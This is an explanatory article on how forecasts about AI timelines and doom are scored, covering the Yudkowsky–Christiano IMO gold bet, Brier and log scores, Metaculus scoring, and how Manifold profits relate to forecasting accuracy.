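# Track records of AI doomsday and short-timeline forecasts, and how prediction markets score forecasters

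## How a forecast about AI is scored

For decades, researchers, company heads and commentators have predicted when artificial intelligence (AI) would match human abilities. AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though forecasters set different thresholds for it. A short-timeline forecast predicts AGI, or something similar, within about ten years of the forecast. A doomsday forecast predicts that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity, whether or not it gives a date. Some of the predicted dates have passed and others fall at the end of 2026, so it is now possible to start checking the forecasters' records.

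The methods for scoring forecasts about AI come largely from meteorology. The US Weather Bureau was already grading probability forecasts of rain in 1950. Two websites now apply similar methods to questions about AI. On both, a question resolves when someone rules on whether the event happened, under criteria written beforehand. On Metaculus, volunteers enter probabilities and receive a score once the question resolves. On Manifold, a prediction market, traders bet play money called mana. A trader's profit is a different measure from a forecaster's score, and the two can diverge.

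### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that AI will end humanity by 2035 is making two predictions at once. The capability claim is that a sufficiently powerful AI will exist early enough. The conditional claim is that catastrophe follows if such an AI exists. Multiplied together, they give roughly the probability of catastrophe by the date:

P(catastrophe by 2035) ≈ P(AGI arrives in time) × P(catastrophe follows by 2035, given AGI)

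The formula leaves out catastrophes that weaker systems might cause. Two people can also agree on the product while disagreeing about both probabilities. If one thinks AGI is 90% likely and catastrophe 10% likely to follow it, and the other reverses those numbers, both put doom by 2035 at 9%. They would still disagree about almost every AI news story before then.

Only the capability claim can routinely be checked. People will be around to see the result whether the claim is right or wrong, and forecasts about many smaller capabilities can be checked in the meantime. The conditional claim can't be tested until the capability arrives, and there will be very few trials after that. A forecast of extinction by a given date can be scored only if it is wrong, because nobody would survive to score a correct one.

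In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano struggled to find a disagreement about AI that they could bet on. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Christiano, also an AI safety researcher, is less pessimistic and expects more gradual change. Christiano (2022) reported in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that they tried to find an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". They settled on a test of capability, whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school pupils.

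Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump in AI ability, from 30% to perhaps 50%. He listed no change in the chance that such an AI would be lethal, which is reasonable because a mathematics medal has little bearing on it.

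### Four conditions for a track record

In May 2022 a blogger who writes as Jotto999 criticized Yudkowsky for calling the slow shifts in Metaculus's AGI forecast "excruciatingly predictable" without publishing a forecast of his own. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) compared this to a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may come, adds that nobody can say when, and takes credit after every fall in the market. The post sets four conditions for a track record: the forecasts must be registered beforehand, be unambiguous enough that people agree on whether the event happened, carry numerical probabilities, and be numerous enough to rule out luck or cherry-picking. People disagree about what the term "track record" should cover, but nobody can compute a score unless the forecasts meet these four conditions.

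Yudkowsky's statement about when AGI will arrive meets only some of these conditions. He wrote that his behaviour "seems to reveal a distribution whose median seems to fall well before 2050". He published this in advance, so it meets the first condition. It fails the second because he did not specify what has to exist for AGI to have arrived, or how early "well before" is. It partly meets the third. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, so the statement implies a probability above 50% by 2050, but not how far above. It is also a single forecast. He explained that he considers naming years "cognitively harmful" and feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions if he relied on them. Jotto999 answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that an untested intuition may be poor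 too. Both may be right, but others can't score a forecast without numbers.

The IMO bet does much better. In February 2022 Christiano published the two probabilities, under 8% from him and over 16% from Yudkowsky. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. According to the company's account, which Willison (2025) relayed in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A Manifold market on the bet resolved to yes, and according to a comment under Christiano's post, he confirmed the result.

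Even so, the question needed a lot of clarification. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted a long list of clarifications on the page of that market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, explaining how he would treat formal proofs, partial credit, running time, and a company that made a hundred attempts and reported the best. He also found that he and Yudkowsky had used different deadlines. His own 8% was for an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had written of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. If an AI had first solved the problems that autumn, Christiano wrote, then "we just weren't predicting the same event". According to Jotto999, Metaculus's AGI question also had ambiguities that might have prevented any resolution. If forecasts about a mathematics contest with published rules and a medal threshold need this much clarification, forecasters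 are unlikely to agree on how to resolve a prediction that AI will "transform everything".

The bet fails the fourth condition because it is a single question, and that question was not chosen at random. Christiano said that Yudkowsky had picked the thing he most disagreed with. He also said that he had first thought 2025 was out of reach, then moved to 8% within a week after looking at past problems and medal cut-offs. AI had not progressed during that week, so the outcome partly tests how well each man had judged olympiad problems.

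### The Brier score and the log score

The two standard ways to score a forecaster who has met the conditions are the Brier score and the log score.

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

A Brier score runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible), and always saying 50% earns exactly 0.25. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the score while at the Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scale ran from 0 to 2. The doubled scale is still used in places, including Fatebook, a site for logging personal predictions, where the score to beat is therefore 0.5, according to *What is a good Brier score?* Anyone quoting a Brier score should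 check which scale it uses.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = ln P(outcome)

Here higher is better. A perfect forecast earns 0 and everything else is negative. Saying 50% earns −0.69.

Both scores are "strictly proper", which Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* to mean that forecasters get a better expected score by stating what they believe than by stating anything else. Some simple scores lack this property. If a forecast's score is the probability it gave to the outcome, so that 80% on an event that happens scores 0.8, forecasters do better by exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a die roll, where a forecaster who knows that a six has a 17% chance scores 0.72 on average by saying so and 0.80 by saying 5%.

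To see why the Brier score does not, let the forecaster believe p and state q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event, which the forecaster can't change. The other term penalizes the distance between the stated probability q and the forecaster's belief p, and is zero only when q = p. With the log score, the expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive below p, zero at p and negative above it, so the expected score is again best when the forecaster reports p. Brier told his colleagues that a forecaster was "fooling nobody but himself" if he put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

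This protection works only for people who care about their average score. A commentator who wants to be remembered for one spectacular hit and have the misses forgotten still gains by exaggerating.

The IMO bet can now be scored, because an AI did reach gold. Yudkowsky gave this outcome "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as a flat 16%. If we treat Christiano's forecast as a flat 8%, Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.84² = 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.92² = 0.85. Their log scores are −1.83 and −2.53. Yudkowsky did better on both measures, but a forecast of 50% would have scored far better than either. The log scores differ by ln 2 because Yudkowsky gave the outcome twice the probability, and Christiano called this difference one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit, since 92% is only slightly more than 84%. One could use the bit to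 justify giving Yudkowsky twice the weight in a later disagreement. Christiano endorsed that way of assigning weights in general, but said it would be reasonable not to update much in this case, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

### What near-certainty costs

The two scores part company when a forecaster is nearly sure and turns out to be wrong. These are the scores for a single forecast at different levels of confidence:

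| Stated probability | Brier if it happens | Brier if it fails to happen | Log score if it happens | Log score if it fails to happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | −∞ |

If a forecaster gives 90% to AGI by some date and the date passes without it, their Brier score is 0.9² = 0.81 and their log score is ln 0.1 = −2.30. Had they said 99%, the scores would have been 0.98 and −4.61, which is a fifth more Brier penalty and double the log penalty. If AGI does arrive by the date, saying 99% instead of 90% improves the Brier score by only 0.01 and the log score by only 0.10. Under the log score, it takes about 24 successes to offset the extra penalty from one failure. Moving from 90% to 99% therefore improves a forecaster's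 expected score only if they believe the event is more than 96% likely under the log score, or more than 94.5% likely under the Brier score.

Taken literally, a statement that AI will certainly kill everyone is a forecast of 100%, and a statement that language models will never do some particular thing is a forecast of 0%. If either is wrong, its log score is minus infinity, which no number of later successes can offset. Readers usually take such statements as rhetoric, perhaps rightly, but then the speaker has given no probability and should not get credit for a 100% forecast if the event occurs. The arithmetic is the same for optimists and sceptics. Someone who gave IMO gold by 2025 a 1% chance scored −4.61 on it, as did someone who gave a 99% chance to AGI by a year that has since passed without it.

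Neither miss proves that the forecaster was badly calibrated, since even a well-calibrated forecaster's 99% forecasts should fail one time in a hundred. But a miss is evidence about which forecaster to trust more. If one person gave 1% to what happened and another gave 50%, the outcome favours the second by fifty to one. Whether that is decisive depends on the other evidence.

The choice of score is partly a matter of taste. Metaculus chose the log score because it is more sensitive at probabilities below 10% and above 90%, where many of the most consequential events lie. But the log score also lets a single careless forecast outweigh years of good ones, so the site limits forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

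### Calibration, discrimination and skill

One forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. In a guide hosted by the World Meteorological Organization, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research advises checking probability forecasts as a set. Such a set can be good in more than one way.

Calibration (meteorologists say "reliability") is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. About 70% of the events a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. A forecaster can have either without the other. For example, suppose Anna and Ben forecast the same ten events, five of which happen. Anna gives every event 50%, so she is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all, and her Brier score is 0.25. Ben gives 60% to the five that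 happen and 40% to the rest. He is poorly calibrated, because all of his 60% events happen, but he discriminates perfectly and gets a better score of 0.16.

The Brier score mixes the two qualities, and it is possible to take it apart:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the probabilities the forecaster gave and how often the events happened, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones, and is closely related to discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened. Kolassa gives an example with 64 forecasts at five probability levels, in which 30 of the events happened. The reliability term is 0.012, the resolution term 0.061 and the uncertainty term 0.249, for a Brier score of 0.199, which looks respectable. The same forecaster would score minus infinity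 under the log score, because two of the eight events they had called impossible happened and one of the eight they had called certain did not.

Uncertainty is the reason why a raw score says so little. Let b be the base rate, the share of events that happened. Someone who states b every time earns a Brier score of b(1 − b). The skill score measures improvement on that:

skill = 1 − Brier / [b(1 − b)]

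A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the base rate, and a negative score is worse than the base rate. In Kolassa's example, the skill score is 1 − 0.199/0.249, or 0.20. Brier's example used ten rain forecasts, with rain on three occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the doubled scale, where a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, so the skill score was 0.55.

A good Brier score is easy to get on questions about rare events, so a better score doesn't always mean more skill. For example, one person might score 0.15 on questions that resolve yes half the time, and another 0.05 on questions that resolve yes one time in twenty. Always forecasting the base rate b would score b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for the first set and 0.0475 for the second, so the skill scores are 0.40 and −0.05. The second person would have done better by forecasting 5% every time. Questions about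 whether AI will do something astonishing by the end of the month mostly resolve no, so a habitual sceptic can get an excellent average score on them without knowing anything about AI.

Splitting a forecast into small questions can exaggerate a believer's accuracy just as much. Suppose someone says every month for five years that there is a 10% chance of AGI within the month, and it never comes. Each forecast has a Brier score of 0.01, so the average is also 0.01. Yet the sixty forecasts together imply a 99.8% probability of AGI within the five years, and a single question about the whole period would have scored 0.996, where the worst possible score is 1. Log scores avoid this problem if they are added up, because the sixty monthly scores sum to −6.3, the same as the score on the single long question.

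Gneiting and Raftery hold that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Otherwise, one forecaster may score better just because the questions were easier. Even on the same question, a forecast made a week before the deadline has an advantage over one made five years earlier.

The skill score removes part of the problem but has its own weaknesses. Its benchmark depends on b, which nobody knows until the results are in. The score is unstable on small sets, and when nothing on the list has happened, b is 0 and the formula divides by zero. A lone forecast of AGI or extinction can therefore never be given a skill score. Gneiting and Raftery add that skill scores are generally improper, meaning that a forecaster can sometimes gain by reporting probabilities they don't believe, although for the Brier version this advantage becomes negligible as the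 number of independent forecasts grows. Forecasts about AI are hard to treat as independent, because one strong new model may settle a dozen questions in the same week.

### Baseline and peer scores on Metaculus

Metaculus builds two scores on the log score. The baseline score compares a forecaster with chance, which for a yes-or-no question means 50%. The formula in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* is

baseline = 100 × [ln P(outcome) − ln 0.5] / ln 2

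Metaculus's baseline score compares a forecast with chance, so a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect one earns +100. An 80% forecast earns +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not, while a 99% forecast earns +99 or −564. In the IMO bet, Yudkowsky's 16% would have earned −164 and Christiano's 8% would have earned −264, a gap of 100 points, or one bit. Chance is easy to beat. The median baseline score on yes-or-no questions was +17 in November 2023, and a 5% forecast on a far-fetched event earns +93 when the event does not happen. Metaculus ranks people by the sum of their baseline scores, which gives an advantage to those who forecast on more questions.

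The peer score compares a forecaster with everybody else on the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between the forecaster's log score and each of the others':

peer = 100 × [ln p − average of ln pᵢ]

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome and the pᵢ are the probabilities the others gave. Suppose three people say 90%, 60% and 30%, and the event happens. Their peer scores are +75, +14 and −90, which add up to zero (apart from rounding), as they must on every question. If a question is easy, everyone's log score is high and nobody gains much. This makes the peer score much the better tool for comparing people who answered different questions. It still depends on the company: +20 against casual visitors is a smaller achievement than +20 against experienced forecasters, and a crowd that shares one mistaken view of AI will produce peer scores close to zero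 all round.

Many AI forecasts are about when something will happen. For these, the forecaster gives a probability curve over possible dates, and Metaculus takes the logarithm of the curve's height at the true date. Being close to that date earns no credit in itself, so someone who puts almost all the probability on 2027 gets almost no credit if the event comes in 2029, unless the curve still has some height there. Public debate about AGI usually cites only a median date, which is not enough to compute this score.

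Both scores are also averages over time. A forecast counts for as long as it stands, and the period before a person's first entry counts as 0. In an example from Metaculus, a question runs for five days and resolves yes. A forecaster who enters 40% on the second day, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth has daily scores of 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27. If a question resolves early, the remaining days also count as 0. A forecaster who was right all along about an AGI question running from 2020 to 2040 would keep only half of the score if AGI came in 2030. Without this rule, people could profit by entering something close to 100% at the start and lowering it later, since a question of the form "by 2040" can resolve before its deadline only if the answer is yes.

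Averaging scores over time rewards people who keep updating their forecasts. Public figures tend to give one number in an interview and not update it. Scoring that number resembles what Metaculus calls a spot score, which is the score of the forecast that stood at one chosen moment.

Jotto999's fourth condition, that forecasts be numerous, mattered a great deal when Metaculus designed its rankings. Metaculus first ranked users by average peer score, and reports that the "winners" had each answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. When it required at least 30 questions, the top places went to people who had answered between 30 and 40. Metaculus then brought anyone with fewer than 40 questions up to 40 by adding imaginary ones, each scored 0. Under that rule, a person whose only forecast is one about AI that scored +200 averages +5.

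## What a profit on Manifold measures

Manifold users buy and sell shares in outcomes instead of submitting probabilities to be scored, and the site totals their gains and losses in mana. Under ideal conditions, this profit would measure accuracy in a way closely related to the log score. Real trading departs from those conditions in several ways, and some of the departures are largest on questions about distant events such as AGI.

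### Who decides the outcome, and what mana is worth

Any Manifold user can create a question, and its creator also decides how it resolves. Under Manifold's FAQ as of April 2026, creators may use their own judgement, and moderators overturn their decisions only in exceptional circumstances. Creators can resolve a question to a percentage if the outcome falls between yes and no. Moderators can also cancel a question. Traders then get their stakes back, and anyone who had sold shares at a profit has to return the profit.

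Bayesian Investor's *Manifold Markets* (2024), a trader's review of the site, contrasts Manifold with platforms where a staff member checks each question's wording and later rules on it. On Manifold, traders have to judge for themselves whether the criteria are clear and the creator is fair. Someone who bets that AI will "replace programmers" is therefore betting partly on how the question's creator will interpret those words. A trader who posts as Manifold user, defending the site against a critic, estimated that about one in twenty of the big questions has a problem with its criteria, and thought this too rare to affect the top traders' profits much.

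Everyone starts with 1,000 mana and can buy more, but can't convert it into cash. *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, a forum post from April 2024, reported that Manifold was changing the rate from 100 mana per dollar to 1,000. A profit of 10,000 mana was therefore worth $100 before the change and $10 after it.

Manifold also ran markets with cash prizes from September 2024 to 28 March 2025, according to *Manifold (prediction market)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ* describes a second version of selected questions, on the same page, where eligible US residents bet a separate currency called sweepcash and could withdraw their winnings. In a letter to investors that March, Manifold's chief executive, Stephen Grugett, wrote that fewer people than expected had used the scheme and that it made the site confusing. He also wrote that looser US regulation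 had strengthened competitors such as the real-money site Kalshi, and that Manifold planned to become the leading platform for forecasting AI. Manifold now uses only play money.

### How the market maker sets a price

Most trades on Manifold are with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. A YES share pays 1 mana if the event happens and a NO share pays 1 mana if it does not, so one of each is always worth 1 mana in total. The price of a YES share can be read as the probability of the event.

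Manifold's *Maniswap* gives the formula. The market maker holds a pool of y YES shares and n NO shares, and keeps their product constant:

yn = k

The price of a YES share is

P = n / (y + n)

Suppose the pool holds 100 shares of each kind. Then k is 10,000 and the price is 50%. A trader bets 20 mana on YES. The program turns the mana into 20 YES shares and 20 NO shares and adds them to the pool, which now holds 120 of each. It then gives the trader enough YES shares to bring the product back to 10,000. Since 10,000/120 is 83.3, the trader receives 120 − 83.3 = 36.7 YES shares. The pool now has 83.3 YES and 120 NO, so the new price is 120/203.3, or 59%. If the event happens, the shares pay 36.7 mana and the trader gains 16.7. If it doesn't, the trader loses 20.

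The average price in this trade was 0.545 mana per share, but the price rose during the purchase and reached 0.59 by the end. A trader who thinks the event is 59% likely should stop there, because shares cost less than their expected payout until the price reaches 0.59 and more after that. People read the price as a forecast because traders will push it to the probability they believe if they have enough mana, pay no fees and have no better use for the mana.

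A bet moves the price less when the pool is larger. With 1,000 shares of each kind instead of 100, the same 20 mana would buy 39.6 shares and move the price only to 51%. Moving it to 59% would take 200 mana, and the trader would gain ten times as much if right. A trader can therefore earn far more by correcting an error in a popular market than by correcting the same error in an obscure one.

The formula above applies to a market that opens at 50%. Manifold's 2022 *Guide to Market Types* describes a general version in which the creator chooses an opening probability w and the program keeps a weighted product, y^w × n^(1−w), constant. By early 2024, Bayesian Investor had the impression that every market opened at 50%. Traders can post limit orders, which are standing offers to bet at a fixed price. The site fills a new bet from these orders before using the market maker.

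### The link between profit and the log score

The economist Robin Hanson designed a market maker for which the link between profit and accuracy is exact. Let a be the number of YES shares traders hold and c the number of NO shares. The total they have paid, apart from a constant, is

C = b ln(e^(a/b) + e^(c/b))

where b sets how much mana it takes to move the price. The price of a YES share is the rate at which C rises with a:

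p = e^(a/b) / (e^(a/b) + e^(c/b))

Now suppose a trader buys YES shares until the price has risen from p to q. Rearranging the two formulas gives C = c − b ln(1 − p), and c does not change, so the purchase costs b ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]. The odds p/(1 − p) equal e^((a−c)/b), so the number of shares bought is b times the logarithm of the new odds divided by the old odds. If the event does not happen, the trader loses the cost. If it does, the trader receives 1 mana per share, less the cost. The profits are

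b ln(q/p) if YES

b ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] if NO

Since ln(q/p) = ln q − ln p, and likewise for NO, the trader earns b times the difference between the new price's log score and the old price's. This also holds for a trader who buys NO shares and moves the price down.

Profit in such a market measures how much a trader improved on the existing price. Suppose b is 100 and a question opens at 50%. Anna moves the price to 80%, Ben moves it from there to 90%, and the event happens. Anna earns 100 × ln(0.8/0.5) = 47 mana and Ben earns 100 × ln(0.9/0.8) = 12, even though Ben's forecast was more accurate. If Carla also believed 90% but arrived after Ben, she would have no reason to trade and would earn nothing, the same as someone with no opinion.

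Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022) defends this feature on the grounds that without it, people could get rich by forecasting that the sun will rise tomorrow. When traders bet against each other, a positive total means roughly that the trader has on average been better than the others. It is only a rough measure because the pool is a subsidy that traders as a group can win. In Hanson's market with b at 100, a question that opens at 50% can pay out up to 69 mana more than traders put in.

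Manifold's own formula gives something close to Hanson's result. If L is the square root of k, moving the price from p to q earns

L[√((1 − p)/p) − √((1 − q)/q)] if YES

L[√(p/(1 − p)) − √(q/(1 − q))] if NO

This too is an improvement in a score, though not in the log score. It is strictly proper. Write t for √(q/(1 − q)), and let r be the trader's real belief. Their expected profit is a constant minus L[r/t + (1 − r)t], which is greatest when t² = r/(1 − r), that is, when q = r. Here are the profits from moving a price up from 50%, with both L and b set to 100:

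| New price | Manifold's formula, if YES | Manifold's formula, if NO | Hanson's market, if YES | Hanson's market, if NO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | +16.7 | −20.0 | +16.6 | −19.9 |
| 90% | +66.7 | −200.0 | +58.8 | −160.9 |
| 99% | +89.9 | −895.0 | +68.3 | −391.2 |

Manifold's formula is almost the same as the log score near 50%, but it penalizes confident errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily.

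### Why real profits depart from accuracy

The derivation assumes that traders move the price to the probability they believe and then hold their shares until the question resolves. In practice they choose how much to bet. A trader who wins nine even-money bets of 10 mana and then loses one of 1,000 is right nine times out of ten but loses 910 mana overall.

One staking rule would remove this problem. When the price is p, a trader who believes the probability is q puts a fraction q of their whole balance on YES and the rest on NO. (The two sides partly cancel, so this amounts to a smaller bet on one side, which gamblers call the Kelly bet.) The balance is then multiplied by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it does not, so its logarithm grows by exactly the trader's improvement in log score over the market price. But few people bet this way consistently, and the rule ties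 log score to the percentage growth of the balance, not to profit in mana. A user who turns 1,000 mana into 2,000 has grown their balance by a larger percentage than one who turns a million into 1,010,000, though the second has ten times the profit.

Borrowing makes the size of a trader's stakes matter even more. Under the rules of April 2026, a free account could borrow up to the value of its equity without interest, and a Premium subscriber up to three times that value. Forecasting newsletter (2025) describes a user who noticed that prices seldom get close to 100% even for near-certainties, borrowed heavily from other users and from Manifold to bet, and lost the mana. Someone who buys shares at 98% gains 2 mana per hundred shares if right and loses 98 if wrong, so one loss cancels 49 wins. A trader who borrows to make such bets can be right nearly every time and still end up with a negative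 balance.

Traders can also profit by being fast. If a laboratory announces a result that settles a question trading at 50%, the first person to read the announcement can move the price to 99%. In Hanson's market with b at 100, that would earn 68 mana, compared with 47 for Anna, who moved the price from 50% to 80% before anyone knew the answer. Manifold advises users that there is a lot of mana in being first to act on public news. One Manifold user reported trading this way, but said it had become about a tenth as effective once creators had to fund their own pools, because creators now usually closed questions before the answer was known, and the opportunities that remained were generally worth cents.

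A trader's balance includes bonuses, so profit is the better figure to look at. In April 2026 a user who made at least one bet a day could collect up to 25 mana daily, or about 9,000 a year, however bad the bets were. Referring a new user earned 1,000. Users can also buy mana, and Astral Codex Ten noted in 2022 that this would have destroyed its value as a sign of skill if Manifold had not displayed trading profits instead. Fees reduce what traders earn. One Manifold user estimated that under the rules introduced in 2024, the fee on a trade at 50% was about 3.5%. That is enough to leave a price almost two percentage points away from what traders believe, because correcting it would cost more than it earned.

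Traders also choose their questions. Choosing well takes some skill, because a trader has to know when the price is wrong, but the size of the profit depends on how wrong other people were. For example, a market might open at 50% on an event that nearly everyone would put at 2%. With a pool of 100 shares of each kind, the first trader to move the price down to 2% earns 86 mana if the event doesn't happen. The same person might earn nothing on a question about AI progress where a dozen well-informed traders had already set the price.

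Finally, a trader can sell before the question resolves and make a profit that doesn't depend on the outcome. Suppose a question asks whether AGI will arrive by 2030. Dan buys 100 YES shares for 30 mana, an impressive new model raises the price, and he sells the shares for 50. He has made 20 mana whether or not AGI arrives. He may have foreseen the new model, or only that other people would get excited about it. Limit orders allow something similar. Manifold gives the example of a user who thinks the chance of humans reaching Mars before 2030 is between 25% and 30%, and who offers 100 mana on YES at 25% and 280 mana on NO at 30%. If other traders accept both offers, the user has paid 380 mana for 400 shares of each kind, which together pay 400 mana whatever happens, so the user gains 20 mana from other traders' changes of opinion.

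### What profiles and leagues show

A Manifold profile shows the user's betting streak and a graph of their profit over time. Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?* explains that users could once inflate the graph by adding mana to a market's pool as a subsidy, placing their bet, and then taking the subsidy back. The deeper pool let them buy more shares before the price moved. Manifold stopped this by making subsidies impossible to withdraw and adding them to the pool slowly, at random times.

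Leagues compare users over a shorter period. Manifold's *Ian James public leagues writeup*, an early design note, proposed groups of 30 people with portfolios of similar value, ranked each week by profit, because beginners would find a single site-wide leaderboard discouraging. Grouping by portfolio would also have reduced the advantage of large stakes. By Season 28, in August 2025, the leagues had monthly seasons, and users moved up or down between tiers, with Masters, Diamond and Platinum the highest, according to the background to a user's question on Manifold. A month is a short time in which to judge a forecaster, because someone who bets mostly on questions about 2030 will have had almost none of them resolve.

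Only "ranked" questions count towards leagues. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* lets moderators exclude questions that resemble coin flips, questions about the market itself, questions whose answers only the creator and friends could know, and questions that can never be resolved. It lists whether AI will kill all humans among the questions that can never be resolved.

### Whales vs Minnows

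Self-referential questions had by then caused Manifold a lot of trouble. Users call a market "whalebait" when winning means predicting how much the site's richest traders, the whales, will spend. The most notorious was "Whales vs Minnows" in 2023, whose outcome depended only on how its own traders behaved.

The market's creator lost about $29,000 on it. A later Astral Codex Ten post originally said this was all of his savings, but he said in the comments that it was about 20% of them. He also wrote that he had spent months trying to warn Manifold about gambling problems, and that another user had lost about $6,000 on a different self-referential market. Manifold refunded him, which he thought might encourage others to take similar risks.

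According to one Manifold user, the market accounted for half the profit of the site's top trader at the time. The user was defending Manifold and gave no breakdown of the figures. The same account says that one of the market's two biggest winners later lost all the winnings on bad predictions, while the other was still the site's third-best trader after Manifold stopped counting whalebait profits. Although only one of them was an excellent forecaster, total profit would have made both look like one for a while.

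Manifold responded by hiding whalebait markets and excluding them from the leaderboard for top traders. In 2024 it also made creators pay for their own pools, cut their bonuses for attracting traders, and stopped offering loans. A Manifold user argued that these changes had dealt with most ways of earning mana without forecasting. Manifold has since brought loans back. Profits from 2023, late 2024 and 2026 were therefore earned under different rules, and a lifetime total may combine all three.

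### Losses on bets that have not resolved

Profit figures also include unrealised losses, which are losses on bets that have not resolved. A user of the rationalist forum LessWrong, plex, raised this after looking at a table of Manifold's top referrers, the people whose links bring in new traders. Traders who had joined through well-known rationalists had lost mana as a group, although rationalists put a lot of effort into being well calibrated.

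Plex suggested an explanation based on their own account, which showed an overall loss of 192 mana, less than two dollars at either exchange rate. Every resolved bet had made a profit or broken even, and all but one of the unresolved bets had lost value or stayed level. Most of the losses were on distant events that most people thought unlikely. Plex therefore asked Manifold for a column showing profits from resolved bets only, and argued that the existing figure turned distant questions into a contest to predict other traders' opinions.

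The complaint about the existing figure is sound. When a bet is valued at the current price, its gain or loss shows whether other traders have moved towards the bettor's view or away from it, and those traders may be wrong. This valuation can also overstate the bettor's profit. In the worked trade above, the 36.7 shares cost 20 mana, and at the new price of 59% they are valued at 21.6. The trader appears to have made 1.6 mana just by moving the price, but selling the shares back to the pool would return only the original 20.

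But counting only resolved bets would be worse in one respect. A question about whether something will happen by 2035 can resolve early only to YES, so people who bet YES on such questions see their wins resolve first, while their losses stay open until the deadline. Suppose Eve buys 100 YES shares at 20% on each of ten such questions, for 200 mana in total, and only one of the events ever happens. When it does, her resolved bets show a perfect record and a profit of 80 mana, but by the time the other nine resolve to NO, she will have lost 100 mana overall. If plex's distant bets were of this kind, a perfect record on the resolved ones would do little to show whether plex is a good forecaster.

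Others who replied to plex doubted that there was much to explain. One attributed the results to chance and pointed out that Yudkowsky and another popular referrer had mostly brought in people to bet on LK-99, a material that some researchers claimed in 2023 was a room-temperature superconductor. Many of those people had been confidently wrong. Nearly all the top referrers' recruits had lost mana, whether or not the referrer was a rationalist, and these two referrers' recruits had done somewhat better than the average for the top ten. Plex accepted that the rationalists were not unusual in this, though someone else noted that the rest of the leaderboard seemed to be doing much better. The table is poor evidence about rationalists because it measures the results of people who clicked on a link, most of them new to the site, rather than the skill of the person who posted it.

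Another reply was that long bets on Manifold were a bad investment even for someone who was right, because they tied up mana that a good trader could use to earn more on short bets. Astral Codex Ten gave the example of a professional wrestler whose chance of becoming US president stood at 9% on Manifold. Betting an entire starting balance of 1,000 mana against him would have earned 35 mana over two and a half years. Bayesian Investor found the same problem with a question that put the chance of medicine mastering head transplants within ten years at 7%. A NO share cost 93% of its payout, so a nearly guaranteed win would return less than 1% a year.

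Some creators try to prevent this. In *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, Zvi reserves the right to resolve a question early if it has several years to run, trades below 10% or above 90%, and has a price that seems to reflect interest rates more than doubt. Loans help too, but the free ones are limited, and in April 2026 Manifold charged 0.03% a day on the rest, or about 11% a year. Interest on a 93-mana loan would exceed the 7-mana profit from the head-transplant bet within nine months. A trader who is sure that a distant AI forecast is wrong may still have good reason not to bet against it, and would then earn no profit from being right.

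## How accurate prediction platforms are on AI questions

People often judge forecasters by whether they beat the crowd forecast, which is the market price on Manifold or the combined forecast on Metaculus. The more accurate the crowd is, the harder this test is to pass. Across all their questions, both crowds do better than chance, but their advantage shrinks quickly on questions that are far from resolving. Neither has much of a track record on AI forecasts made more than a year ahead.

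### The headline Brier scores

Manifold's *Calibration* page groups resolved markets by their probability and plots how often each group resolved yes. It reports an overall Brier score of 0.174 and describes anything between 0.1 and 0.2 as "very good", but whether a score is good depends on the base rate. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a forum post from August 2026, reports that about 36% of Manifold's markets resolve yes. Always predicting 36% would score 0.23, which gives Manifold a skill score of about 0.24. This figure is rough because the two sources cover slightly different markets.

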